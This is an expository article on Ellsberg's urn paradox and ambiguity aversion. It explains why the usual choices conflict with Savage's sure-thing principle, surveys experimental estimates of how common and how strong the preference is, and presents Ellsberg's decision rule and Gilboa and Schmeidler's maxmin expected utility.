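# Ellsberg's paradox and the experimental evidence for ambiguity aversion

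## Ellsberg's urn bets and the axiom they violate

The Ellsberg paradox is a pattern of choices between simple bets that no assignment of probabilities can explain. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to a similar bet with unknown odds, even when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. Decision theorists call this preference ambiguity aversion. It conflicts with subjective expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, in which people act on a single set of probabilities whether or not they have been told the odds. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, set out two versions of the bets in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* in 1961.

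The simpler version uses two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the bettor can confirm this. The unknown urn also holds only red and black balls, but nobody tells the bettor the mix, and there may be anything from 0 to 100 red ones. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball taken at random has that colour, and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg asked four questions, which are worth answering before reading on:

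1. Drawing from the unknown urn, is it better to bet on red or on black, or does it not matter?
2. Drawing from the known urn, is it better to bet on red or on black?
3. For a bet on red, which urn is better?
4. For a bet on black, which urn is better?

Most people whom Ellsberg asked had no colour preference in questions 1 and 2, and chose the known urn in both 3 and 4. Some were indifferent throughout, and a small minority chose the unknown urn in both 3 and 4. The questions fix the colour in advance because a bettor free to pick it could choose between red and black by tossing a fair coin, and would then have exactly a one-half chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever its mix.

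### Reading probabilities off choices

Frank Knight drew the contrast between the two urns earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Dice and insurance tables involve risk, because one can calculate the odds or count past cases. Later writers often took Knight to mean that people facing unmeasurable uncertainty have no probabilities in mind. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) reject that reading in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. They argue that Knight's distinction concerned whether objective probabilities were available, and that he believed people without them still formed an estimate and acted on it.

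Knight had already made Ellsberg's comparison, between a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls and another who knows the proportion. Knight thought the first man would have to act as if the chances were equal if he had to bet. Ellsberg found this passage long after he began asking people his urn questions, and their answers contradicted it.

By the 1950s Knight's distinction seemed to many theorists to have lost its point, because they had found a way to measure belief without any statistics. One watches what a person is willing to bet on. Somebody who would rather stake a $100 prize on rain than on snow evidently thinks rain the likelier of the two. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, whose first edition appeared in 1954, built a full theory on this idea. Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy a short list of postulates,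 that person chooses as if maximising

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of an act, u measures how much the person values each one, and p₁ to pₙ are the person's own probabilities for the events that bring them about. This is subjective expected utility. Neither the probabilities nor the utilities go in as assumptions; an observer recovers both from the choices.

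The two postulates that matter most for the urns are complete ordering and the sure-thing principle. Complete ordering means that a person can compare any two acts, and that someone who prefers f to g and g to h does not prefer h to f. Savage illustrates the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and wonders how the next presidential election will turn out. He would buy if the Republican won, and he would also buy if the Democrat won, so he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

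For the formal theory Savage restated the idea as a rule about payoffs. Take two bets on tomorrow's weather:

| | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $20 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Both bets pay $20 on a dry day, so that payoff is no reason to prefer either one. A person who prefers bet 1 must therefore still prefer it if the $20 is changed to $0 or $500 in both rows. Savage knew of no other principle of decision that people accept so readily, except possibly complete ordering. He granted that the postulates were crude as a prediction of behaviour. For him, their chief use was "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to catch contradictions among one's beliefs.

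### The contradiction in the two urns

Suppose that a bettor does have a probability q for drawing red from the unknown urn. The probability of black is then 1 − q, and in the known urn both colours have probability 1/2. Every bet has the same two prizes, so the bettor should simply take whichever bet is likelier to win. Choosing the known urn for red requires

1/2 > q,

and choosing it for black requires

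1/2 > 1 − q, which is the same as q > 1/2.

No value of q satisfies both inequalities. For the minority who take the unknown urn both times, the inequalities are reversed, and again no value satisfies both. If a bettor is indifferent between the colours, q must be 1/2, so even one strict preference between the urns is a contradiction.

Since subjective expected utility follows from Savage's postulates, the bettor must violate at least one of them. To identify the violation, Ellsberg imagined putting all 200 balls into one urn, each marked with the urn it came from. For a bettor who prefers the known urn, the argument is as follows.

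- The bettor would rather win on a known-urn red than on an unknown-urn red. Both bets lose on a known-urn black. By the sure-thing principle the preference survives if both bets win there instead.
- The bettor now prefers winning on any known-urn ball to winning on an unknown-urn red or a known-urn black. But each urn supplied 100 of the 200 balls, so winning on any known-urn ball is exactly as good as winning on any unknown-urn ball. Complete ordering permits the exchange.
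- After the exchange both bets win on an unknown-urn red. By the sure-thing principle the preference survives if both lose there instead.
- What remains is a preference for winning on an unknown-urn black over winning on a known-urn black, the opposite of the answer to question 4.

The derivation uses both postulates, so a bettor could in principle escape by giving up either of them. Ellsberg's other urn removes that choice.

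### The three-colour urn

A single urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. The bettor chooses first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

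(Black and yellow together make up 60 balls.)

A very frequent answer is I over II and IV over III. The two pairs are identical except that a yellow ball pays nothing on either bet in the first pair and $100 on either bet in the second. Under the sure-thing principle, a payoff that both bets share must not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. The reverse answer, II over I and III over IV, also violates the principle, though Ellsberg met it less often.

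No probabilities for red, black and yellow are consistent with both preferences. Call these probabilities r, b and y. Preferring I to II means r > b, but preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. Changing the size of the prizes does not remove the contradiction, because the utilities cancel out of both comparisons.

These answers appeal to people because they favor the bets with known odds. Bet I wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, while the chance for bet II may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Bet IV wins with a chance of exactly 2/3, while the chance for bet III may lie anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Adding the prize on yellow doesn't change the comparison of red with black, but it changes which of the two bets has known odds. The dispute over the paradox is about whether that is a legitimate reason to switch from red to black. Defenders of Savage argue that the prize on yellow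 should not affect the choice, because both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, and otherwise the bettor faces the original choice between red and black. The usual answers make sense only if a person may care, before any ball is drawn, about how well they know the odds of the bet as a whole.

Ellsberg named this further consideration ambiguity. It depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of a person's information about how likely events are. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves because relevant information is missing, whereas under risk the probabilities are known and only the outcome is uncertain. Ellsberg expected a good deal of ambiguity about the results of research and development, the performance of a new president or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

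Ambiguity in this sense is far from complete ignorance. The bettor at the three-colour urn knows that red has a chance of 1/3, and may be quite sure that "black or yellow" is twice as likely as red. Theorists had already proposed rules for complete ignorance, such as choosing the act whose worst payoff is highest, but these cannot explain the usual answers either. All four bets have the same worst payoff, $0, and the same best payoff, $100, so such rules make the bettor indifferent. Ellsberg proposed a different rule, which gives extra weight to the lowest expected payoff that is reasonable given the bettor's information.

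### Why risk aversion is not the explanation

In expected utility theory, risk aversion does not explain a preference for the known urn, though people who choose it often describe the choice as ordinary caution. Risk aversion in that theory comes from the curvature of the utility function. A second $100 adds less utility than the first, so a risk-averse person prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $200. The urn bets have only two prizes, $100 and $0. If the bettor's average estimate of the chance of winning is m, a bet is worth m·u($100) + (1 − m)·u($0), which rises with m and depends on nothing else about the bet. Bettors should therefore be indifferent between two bets with the same m, however risk-averse they are.

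That reply presupposes Savage's theory, and somebody who has just rejected an axiom may not be impressed by it. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, gives an argument that needs only the everyday idea that a riskier bet is one whose payoff varies more. Let P be the unknown chance of winning, with mean m, and let Y be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The variance of Y is the average variance for each possible value of P, plus the variance that comes from not knowing P:

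Var(Y) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P) = (m − E[P²]) + (E[P²] − m²) = m(1 − m).

The spread of P cancels out of the variance of the payoff. Whelan's example compares a chance known to be 0.5 with a chance that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The known chance gives a variance of 0.25. In the uncertain case, the variance is 0.16 for either value, and uncertainty about which value is true adds 0.09, for the same total of 0.25. Since the bet can only win or lose, the whole distribution of payoffs is also the same in both cases, so no measure of risk based on that distribution can distinguish them.

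This result holds only for a single draw. Over two draws from the same urn, with the first ball put back, the number of wins has a larger variance in the uncertain case (0.68 against 0.50), because an unfavourable mix hurts both bets. Someone who treats the single bet as one of a series therefore has some reason to be cautious, though Ellsberg's question concerned one ball. The calculation also assumes that the bettor is willing to average over the possible mixes to reach m. It does not prove that someone who refuses to do so is wrong, but that person can no longer call the preference an aversion to variance. Whelan adds that the result tends to surprise people, and suggests that some apparent ambiguity aversion may be a mistake about risk. With many continuous quantities, doubt about the average does increase the variance, and people may carry that intuition over to bets where it is false.

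### What Ellsberg had as evidence

Ellsberg did not run an experiment. He gathered answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions* (Zappia, 2016) describes these as private conversations and faculty seminars at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern, Yale and RAND, where Ellsberg questioned the audience. He gave no counts, and the answers are of little use for estimating how common the preference is. Laboratory studies later addressed that question.

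In the informal answers, many people still chose the known urn for a bet on red when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, so they were doing more than breaking a tie. Seeing a small sample from the unknown urn first, such as two red balls and two black, made people somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, but the pattern remained.

Ellsberg was mainly interested in what people did after they understood that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Savage had made this the proper test. The French economist Maurice Allais had earlier caught Savage violating the theory in a choice between gambles with known probabilities. On reflection, Savage reversed his choice and said he had corrected an error. On this view, no number of careless violations refutes a normative theory, but the theory is in difficulty if people who accept it study a case carefully and still want to violate it.

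Ellsberg reported mixed results on that test. Gerard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them, but felt guilty and went back to further analysis. Others, among whom Ellsberg included Savage, had been committed to the axioms and were dismayed to find that they wanted to keep violating them.

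The claim about Savage rests on Ellsberg's word, but the archives give it some support. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, dates the test to February 1958 and finds no objection to the story in Savage's publications or surviving letters. When the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, a close ally, asked him about it in 1962, Savage did not deny it and wrote that there might be "a grain of truth in what he is trying to say". The lack of an objection is weak evidence that Savage agreed, and he kept the theory. In letters to the economist William Fellner, he called its assumptions unsatisfactory in certain ways but said he knew of no better ones that would support a mathematical theory.

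According to Zappia, Raiffa instead concluded from the same kind of answers that people needed teaching, because those who at first broke the axioms followed them once they had learned another way of looking at the problem. Fellner, however, had found that many very intelligent people kept the preference that violated the axioms after a fair hearing of both sides. Neither report shows how most people would behave after careful instruction.

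Ellsberg closed with four propositions for others to test:

1. Some states of information are identifiably high in ambiguity.
2. In these states many reasonable people tend to violate Savage's axioms in certain choices.
3. They do so deliberately, and do not readily change their minds on reflection.
4. A definite decision rule can describe some of the patterns in their violations.

Ellsberg left open whether people who violate the axioms choose well. He saw no obvious reason to think that they would do worse in the long run than if they forced themselves to follow the axioms, but conceded that their own reasons were not uniquely compelling either. He wrote "I am included among them" and gave this as one reason for refusing to dismiss their behaviour as irrational.

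## How common and how strong ambiguity aversion is

Ellsberg's informal polling did not establish what share of people prefer known odds or how much they will give up to have them. Experimenters began measuring both within three years of his article. Their results vary widely, partly because they measure the preference in different ways.

### Measuring the preference

The simplest method is direct choice, in which subjects bet on either the known or the unknown urn for the same prize. This shows what share of them prefer each urn but gives little information about how strong their preferences are.

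An experimenter can measure the strength of ambiguity aversion by asking for the smallest sure amount a bettor would accept in place of a bet. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a red ball is drawn, and the bettor would accept $40 in place of it if the ball comes from the known urn, but only $32 if it comes from the unknown urn. The ambiguity premium is the difference, $8, which is 16% of the $50 expected value of either bet if red and black are equally likely.

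The experimenter can also keep the amounts of money fixed and change the odds, replacing red balls in the known urn with black ones until the bettor is indifferent between the two urns. If that happens at 42 red balls, the bettor's matching probability is 42%, and the ambiguity premium is 8 percentage points. A matching probability above 50% would indicate ambiguity seeking.

Risk aversion does not affect matching probabilities, because both bets offer the same prize. It does affect prices, which is why the bettor in the example accepts $40 for a known bet worth $50 on average. Researchers still use prices. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026), in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, released data on 4,486 decisions in which participants named the most they would stake to enter an urn bet. They warn that these stakes are only a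 proxy for what a bet was worth to the participant, because a higher stake also improved the chance of entering the draw.

Direct choice also forces subjects who find the two urns equally good to name one, and they may take the known urn merely to break the tie. These subjects do not violate Savage's axioms, so a count of raw choices can overstate how many people do. Experimenters address this by accepting "indifferent" as an answer, by paying more for a win from the unknown urn, or by making the known odds slightly worse, as Ellsberg did with his 49 red balls.

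Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, used the last of these devices with an urn of 30 marbles. In one treatment, 9 marbles were green and the other 21 were yellow or blue in an unknown mix. A subject who thinks yellow and blue equally likely gives each a 35% chance, against 30% for green. If that subject still bets on green, they give up five percentage points in their chance of winning to have known odds, and indifference cannot explain the choice. Oechssler and Roomets classed around 40% of subjects as ambiguity averse.

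### The first thirty years of experiments

In *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, Camerer and Weber (1992) reviewed the early work. They attribute ambiguity to "missing information that is relevant and could be known", a more general definition than Ellsberg's. Their example is a choice between two coins, one that has come up heads about half the time in thousands of tosses and another that has been tossed only twice, giving one head and one tail. Many people think both coins are probably fair but would rather bet on the first. The definition also covers cases without urns, such as when experts disagree about a risk and nobody can tell which of them to believe.

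Camerer and Weber listed ten findings, each replicated by more than one study, in order from the simplest and soundest to the most subtle and disputed.

| | Finding | Detail or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subjects make Ellsberg's choices | Typical premium 10% to 20% of expected value or of the winning probability |
| 2 | The preference is strict | It remains when subjects may answer "indifferent" |
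| 3 | It survives partial information | Subjects had seen samples from the ambiguous urn |
| 4 | It survives written arguments | |
| 5 | People prefer a known chance to a known spread of chances with the same average | Premium about 20% of expected value |
| 6 | Aversion grows with the range of possible probabilities | |
| 7 | People seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely | They may be misjudging the average chance |
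| 8 | The effects extend to natural events | Knowledge of the subject matters too |
| 9 | Aversion is weaker for losses than for gains | Weak effect, in need of replication |
| 10 | Attitudes to risk and to ambiguity are unrelated | Measurement error could hide a relation |

The premiums in the first row come from different kinds of experiments. In 1964, Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson first gave their subjects the two-urn problem. About half were averse to ambiguity, and only these went on to choose between pairs of urns, one of which had a wider range for the possible number of red balls. The experimenters played one of each subject's ten choices for $1. Subjects paid on average 72% of the expected value, or 36 cents out of 50, for an urn with exactly 50 red balls instead of one with anywhere from 0 to 100. They paid 28% when the alternative urn held between 40 and 60. These premiums are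 among the largest in the literature, but they were measured only in people selected for being averse.

In a 1979 experiment, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson measured the ambiguity premium as the chance of winning that subjects would give up to keep known odds. Of 19 subjects, 15 gave the usual answers to the three-colour problem, but only 6 still did when the experimenters lowered the chance of red from 1/3 to 0.25. Most of the 15 were therefore unwilling to give up eight percentage points. Camerer and Weber put the typical premium in this experiment at 5 to 10 points, or around 20% of the original chance. In 1989, Shawn Curley and Frank Yates found smaller premiums of 5% to 10% of expected value when the chance of winning was around one half or three quarters.

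In 1968 MacCrimmon gave 35 business executives three problems of Ellsberg's type, some about chance devices and some about events such as a change in a stock price. Only 10% showed the pattern, far fewer than in other studies. Yet almost half of the executives were ambiguity averse when they chose between investing in countries with a record of past frequencies and countries without one. Camerer and Weber don't explain the gap. With so few subjects the 10% is imprecise, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone dislikes unknown odds, or that a person's answers carry over from one kind of problem to another.

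Samples from an ambiguous source provide only some of the missing information. John Chipman tested their effect in 1960 with boxes of 100 matchstick heads and stems. About 67% of subjects preferred an ambiguous box that had yielded four winning sticks in ten to a box with a known 40% chance, which was sensible if they had first assumed the mix was about even. But 70% preferred a known half-and-half box to an ambiguous one that had yielded five of each. Chipman had only ten subjects, though a later study with more kinds of urn and sample replicated most of the results.

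Ellsberg had claimed that people violate the axioms deliberately, and several experimenters tested whether argument would change their minds. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 49 students the three-colour problem with two written statements, one explaining the appeal of avoiding ambiguity and the other explaining the sure-thing principle. Most students found the case for avoiding ambiguity more compelling, and 80% then violated the principle. Oechssler and Roomets counted the same experiment differently and give a range of 51% to 78%. Curley, Yates and a colleague repeated the finding in 1986 with slightly different arguments, and MacCrimmon's executives also kept their choices after reading both sides.

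Camerer and Weber point out that subjects may remain unpersuaded only because the argument was poor, while a stronger argument may press them into giving the answer they think the experimenter wants. Reading a short statement is also much less teaching than Raiffa had in mind. Still, the experiments rule out the simplest version of the view that the choices are slips, which is that people would correct themselves as soon as somebody pointed out the conflict.

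Ambiguity aversion can persist in markets, even though traders see prices and can learn from them. Rakesh Sarin and Martin Weber auctioned urn bets to German students and bankers, and a bet with a known even chance sold for considerably more than an ambiguous one. The difference shrank slightly over several periods but did not disappear. In an experimental insurance market that Camerer ran with Howard Kunreuther, ambiguity had no systematic effect on prices. But subjects in that market knew that the chance of a loss was equally likely to be 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so they were missing much less information than people betting on an urn of unknown contents.

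### Counting the averse

Oechssler and Roomets later collected every experiment on Ellsberg's urns from which they could calculate a percentage of ambiguity-averse subjects, 40 in their working paper and 39 in the published version. In the working paper, the percentages range from 8% to 93%. The simple average is 56.6%, and it hardly changes when they drop the five most extreme studies at each end. Among studies that checked for a strict preference, the average is 51.2%, so ties account for only a small part of the apparent aversion. These averages are a rough guide because they give every study the same weight, whatever its size and design, but they do show that in a typical experiment about half of the subjects are averse.

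Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, doubt that even this much is robust. They used a three-colour problem with decks of red, black and white cards, in which subjects knew only the chance of red, and they varied that chance to find two points of indifference for each subject:

- r₁ is the chance of red at which a bet on red is exactly as good as a bet on black.
- r₂ is the chance of red at which "black or white" is exactly as good as "red or white".

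The sure-thing principle requires r₁ = r₂, because white pays the same on both bets in each comparison. For someone who also thinks black and white are equally likely, both values are 1/3. An ambiguity-averse person will accept somewhat worse odds on red, so r₁ falls below 1/3. They will also stay with "black or white", whose odds are known, even when red is a little more common, so r₂ rises above 1/3.

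The expected gap between the two values was barely present, with r₂ exceeding r₁ by an average of 0.011, or about one percentage point. Around a third of the observations were very close to the point where both equal 1/3. The best-fitting statistical model describes people who treat black and white as equally likely and make frequent errors, somewhat more often toward ambiguity aversion than away from it. A version with no ambiguity aversion fitted only slightly worse.

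Binmore and colleagues found less ambiguity aversion than earlier studies, in large part because they required stronger evidence for it. Had they looked at r₁ alone, they would have classed 53%, 68% and 73% of observations in their three laboratory runs as strongly averse, a majority like those in earlier studies. But a person who thinks black cards are scarce would also have a low r₁. Avoiding ambiguity contradicts the axiom only when a subject does so in both comparisons, and many subjects did so in only one. Binmore and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity is harder to notice in a bet on two colours. They also took unusual care to dispel suspicion of cheating, which may have lowered their figures.

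### Unlikely gains and losses

The experiments so far mostly involve gains with a chance of one third to one half. The preference can reverse at other probabilities. Curley and Yates found in 1985 that about 80% of students disliked ambiguity when the average chance of winning was 0.8, but that students were indifferent to it when the chance was below 0.4. In their 1989 study, subjects wanted compensation for giving up an ambiguous bet with a chance of about 0.25.

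Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, measured ambiguity aversion in a representative sample of the US population. Nearly 3,000 members of an internet panel chose between a box with known contents and a box with unknown contents for a chance to win $15. In one question, each box held balls of two colours, and one colour won. In two others, each box held balls of ten colours, with one winning colour in one question and nine in the other. The software then raised or lowered the chance of winning from the known box over up to four rounds to approximate the matching probability, at which the respondent would be indifferent between the boxes. A final question replaced the prize with a hypothetical loss of $15.

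| | Averse | Neutral | Seeking | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, 1 colour of 10 wins | 19% | 22% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Gain, 1 colour of 2 wins | 52% | 10% | 38% | 47% |
| Gain, 9 colours of 10 win | 58% | 13% | 30% | 77% |
| Loss, 1 colour of 2 loses | 34% | 27% | 40% | 50% |

(Rows may not add to 100% because of rounding.)

Ambiguity aversion is the most common response when the chance of a gain is moderate or high, but more than a third of Americans chose the unknown box in the question closest to Ellsberg's, and a clear majority chose it when a win was unlikely. The preference was weak when the chance of winning was near even, where the median respondent gave up only three percentage points of that chance to avoid the unknown box. Surveys elsewhere found similar or somewhat higher shares of ambiguity-averse respondents at an even chance: 52% of 1,686 Italian bank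 customers, 57% of 92 Ethiopian farmers and 68% of 666 Dutch respondents.

The matching probabilities suggest that people respond too little to how likely an ambiguous event is. They treat a one-in-ten event as more likely than it is and a nine-in-ten event as less likely, shifting both towards one half. Researchers call this pattern likelihood insensitivity. About 81% of the American respondents showed it.

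Subjects' beliefs about the odds could explain the results for unlikely gains. When other experimenters described a chance as "around 0.01", 75% of subjects took it to be above 0.01, and Camerer and Weber note that someone with that belief can prefer the ambiguous bet without violating Savage's theory. This explanation is less plausible for the ten-colour box. A respondent may think one particular colour is common, but one who thinks all ten are equally likely must give each a 10% chance. Dimmock and colleagues ran a separate survey in which some respondents could change the winning colour in the two-colour question. Fewer than 1% did, and their answers were no different on average.

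Michèle Cohen, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Tanois Said provided the early evidence on losses in 1985, when they asked subjects to price bets on 10 French francs. For gains, 59% valued the known even chance above the unknown one, 35% were indifferent and 6% preferred the unknown chance. For losses, the shares were 25%, 42% and 33%. A subject's attitude to ambiguous gains did not significantly help predict their attitude to ambiguous losses. The American survey also found less aversion for losses than for gains, though its measures for the two were positively correlated.

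In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested more than 500 participants on bets involving gains, losses or both. They replicated ambiguity aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but concluded from the full range of bets that it is "the exception, not the rule".

### Differences between countries and people

The results of the largest international comparison differ from other findings on unlikely gains and on losses. *Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) reports one experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students priced bets on two urns, each holding eight numbered balls. One urn held each number from 1 to 8 once, while in the other some numbers could be missing and others repeated. For gains, the average student in every country was ambiguity averse, with a premium equivalent to about eight percentage points of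 winning probability. For losses, the premium was about three points, and the average student was still averse in most countries. Students in Nigeria were an exception and sought ambiguity.

As in the American survey, aversion to ambiguous gains rose with the chance of winning, but at the lowest chances it was weak and did not turn into ambiguity seeking. l'Haridon and colleagues suggest that the method is responsible. Their students priced the known and unknown bets in separate parts of the session, whereas most studies that find ambiguity seeking present the two side by side, and attitudes to ambiguity are strongest when people compare the bets directly. The stakes may also matter, since in a related experiment ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains began to appear only when the prizes were doubled. Until someone varies these features within one large study, it will be unclear whether ambiguity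 seeking for unlikely gains is as general as the American survey suggests.

Individual differences were large and hard to explain. The best model l'Haridon and colleagues built from students' personal characteristics accounted for 3% of the variation between individuals. Even sex, a standard predictor in such work, gives inconsistent results. Women were more averse to ambiguous gains in the l'Haridon study, men were more averse in the American survey, and Binmore and colleagues found no difference.

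Some of the variation is error. Subtracting one price from another, as l'Haridon and colleagues did, combines the errors in both. Matching probabilities also contain error. When Dimmock and colleagues offered respondents known odds ten percentage points above or below the matching probability they had just revealed, 42% contradicted an earlier choice at least once. A single session can therefore give a fair estimate of a group's average while misclassifying many of its members.

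Measuring the same people repeatedly helps to separate error from lasting differences between them. In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) questioned 2,177 members of a Dutch panel in up to six waves between 2018 and 2021. They used the Amsterdam stock index instead of urns. For example, respondents chose between winning €20 if a €1,000 investment in the index grew to more than €1,100 in six months and winning €20 with a known probability. The average matching probability was 35% for this event and 51% for its opposite. These sum to 86%, whereas they would sum to 100% for a person who follows Savage's theory.

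Here too, respondents often erred, with 55% in any one wave giving at least one event a higher matching probability than a broader event that included it. After allowing for such errors, von Gaudecker and colleagues found no systematic change in attitudes over the three years. Ambiguity aversion was about as stable as other researchers have found risk aversion to be, and it carried over from the stock market to bets on winter temperatures.

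The average aversion was again small, equivalent to about three percentage points, but the sample divided into four groups, each 20% to 30% of the total. One group came close to following subjective expected utility. Two groups responded weakly to likelihood, one of them averse to ambiguity on average and the other mildly drawn to it. The last group's choices were too erratic to classify confidently. The group closest to subjective expected utility held the riskiest portfolios and the ambiguity-averse group held the safest, even after adjustment for wealth and risk aversion.

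## How a set of priors explains the choices

Ellsberg's bets show that many people do not act on a single prior, meaning one probability distribution over the colours. They do not show what these people believe instead. The most influential answer is that they hold several priors at once. The argument has four steps:

1. People choose known odds deliberately, and many still do so after reading the case against it.
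2. No single prior fits their choices.
3. Their information leaves many priors open. At the three-colour urn, for instance, they know the chance of red but not how the rest divides between black and yellow.
4. Their belief is therefore best represented by all the priors they consider reasonable.

The weakest step is the final inference to a set of priors, because the other three do not imply it. A follower of Savage also faces many possible urns, but averages over them and gives each colour a chance of 1/3. Somebody could do the same averaging, and so have ordinary beliefs, but still dislike bets with unknown odds because they value bets in an unusual way. Ellsberg allowed for this by assuming, for the purposes of discussion, that people can always weigh the possible distributions and reach a best estimate, though they may have little confidence in it.

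### Ellsberg's rule

Ellsberg's decision rule uses both a best estimate and a set of reasonable distributions. For each bet, the person works out the expected utility under the best estimate and the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The value of the bet is then

ρ · (best-estimate expectation) + (1 − ρ) · (worst expectation),

where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the person's confidence in the best estimate.

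For the three-colour urn, Ellsberg gave $100 a utility of 6 and $0 a utility of 0. The best estimate of each colour's probability is 1/3, and every split of the 60 black and yellow balls counts as reasonable.

| | Best estimate | Worst case | Value if ρ = 1/4 | Value if ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II: black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| III: red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
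| IV: black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The worst case for bet II is an urn with no black balls, and the worst case for bet III is an urn with 60 of them. At both levels of confidence the person gives the usual answers, preferring I to II and IV to III. The difference within each pair is 2(1 − ρ), so the same answers follow whenever confidence is less than complete. At ρ = 1 the differences disappear and the rule becomes subjective expected utility. The shrinking of the differences as confidence rises fits Ellsberg's observation that people became less reluctant to bet on an unknown urn after seeing a small sample from it.

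The rule violates the sure-thing principle because the worst case changes from bet to bet. At ρ = 1/4, black has a weight of 1/12 in bet II, where it wins, and 7/12 in bet III, where it loses. An observer who took these weights for probabilities would conclude that the person's beliefs depend on the prizes. Ellsberg thought the person was being conservative rather than pessimistic, because they act as though the worst case were somewhat likelier than their best estimate implies, without expecting it to happen.

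Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage complaining that the best estimate already takes the bad possibilities into account, so the rule counts them twice. He replied that the rule favours bets whose expected value depends little on which distribution is correct, while giving up little expected value under the best estimate. That is a sensible aim for a cautious person, but it assumes that protection against a mistaken estimate is worth something beyond its effect on expected utility, which a follower of Savage would deny.

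### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a simpler rule and gave it a foundation in axioms. They dropped the best estimate, on the grounds that "the subject has too little information to form a prior". In maxmin expected utility, the value of a bet is

V = min over all p in C of [p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)],

where C is the set of priors. The expression in brackets is Savage's formula. The person calculates it for every prior in the set, keeps the lowest result, and chooses the bet whose lowest result is highest.

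Machina and Siniscalchi apply the formula to the three-colour urn, with utilities of 1 and 0 and a set of priors that contains every split of black and yellow balls.

| | Value | Prior that gives the lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | Any |
| II: black | 0 | No black balls |
| III: red or yellow | 1/3 | No yellow balls |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | Any |

These values give the usual answers, but they are extreme. Bet III is worth no more than bet I, even though it also wins on yellow, and the person would pay nothing for bet II. Most experiments find far smaller premiums, so a realistic version needs a smaller set. Any set produces the usual answers if red stays at 1/3 and the chance of black ranges from below 1/3 to above it. Ellsberg's rule is one way to obtain such a set. With ρ = 1/4, it gives every bet on the urn the same value as maxmin with a chance of black between 1/12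 and 7/12.

The need for a smaller set weakens the argument that the bettor's beliefs follow from the information given. That information doesn't rule out any split of the 60 balls, so a smaller, realistic set must also reflect the bettor's own judgement about which splits are reasonable, or how cautious the bettor is.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern bets whose payoffs may themselves be lotteries with known odds. This makes it possible to mix bets. A half-and-half mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow, for example, pays an even chance of $100 if the ball is black or yellow and nothing if it is red. In this setting the key axiom behind subjective expected utility is independence: a person who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f and any third bet to the same mixture of g and that bet. Independence implies the sure-thing principle, so Ellsberg's choices violate it. Gilboa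 and Schmeidler kept complete ordering and the less disputed axioms, and replaced independence with two weaker conditions:

- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two bets with a payoff that is the same whatever ball comes up does not change which of them the person prefers.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person finds two bets equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The second condition is a preference for hedging. With the full set of priors, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. Their half-and-half mixture is worth 1/3, because each missing black ball is replaced by a yellow one, which keeps the chance of winning at 1/3. Mixing with a constant payoff offers no such protection, so it gives no reason to change one's preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies the axioms exactly when the maxmin formula describes their choices for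 some utility function and some set of priors.

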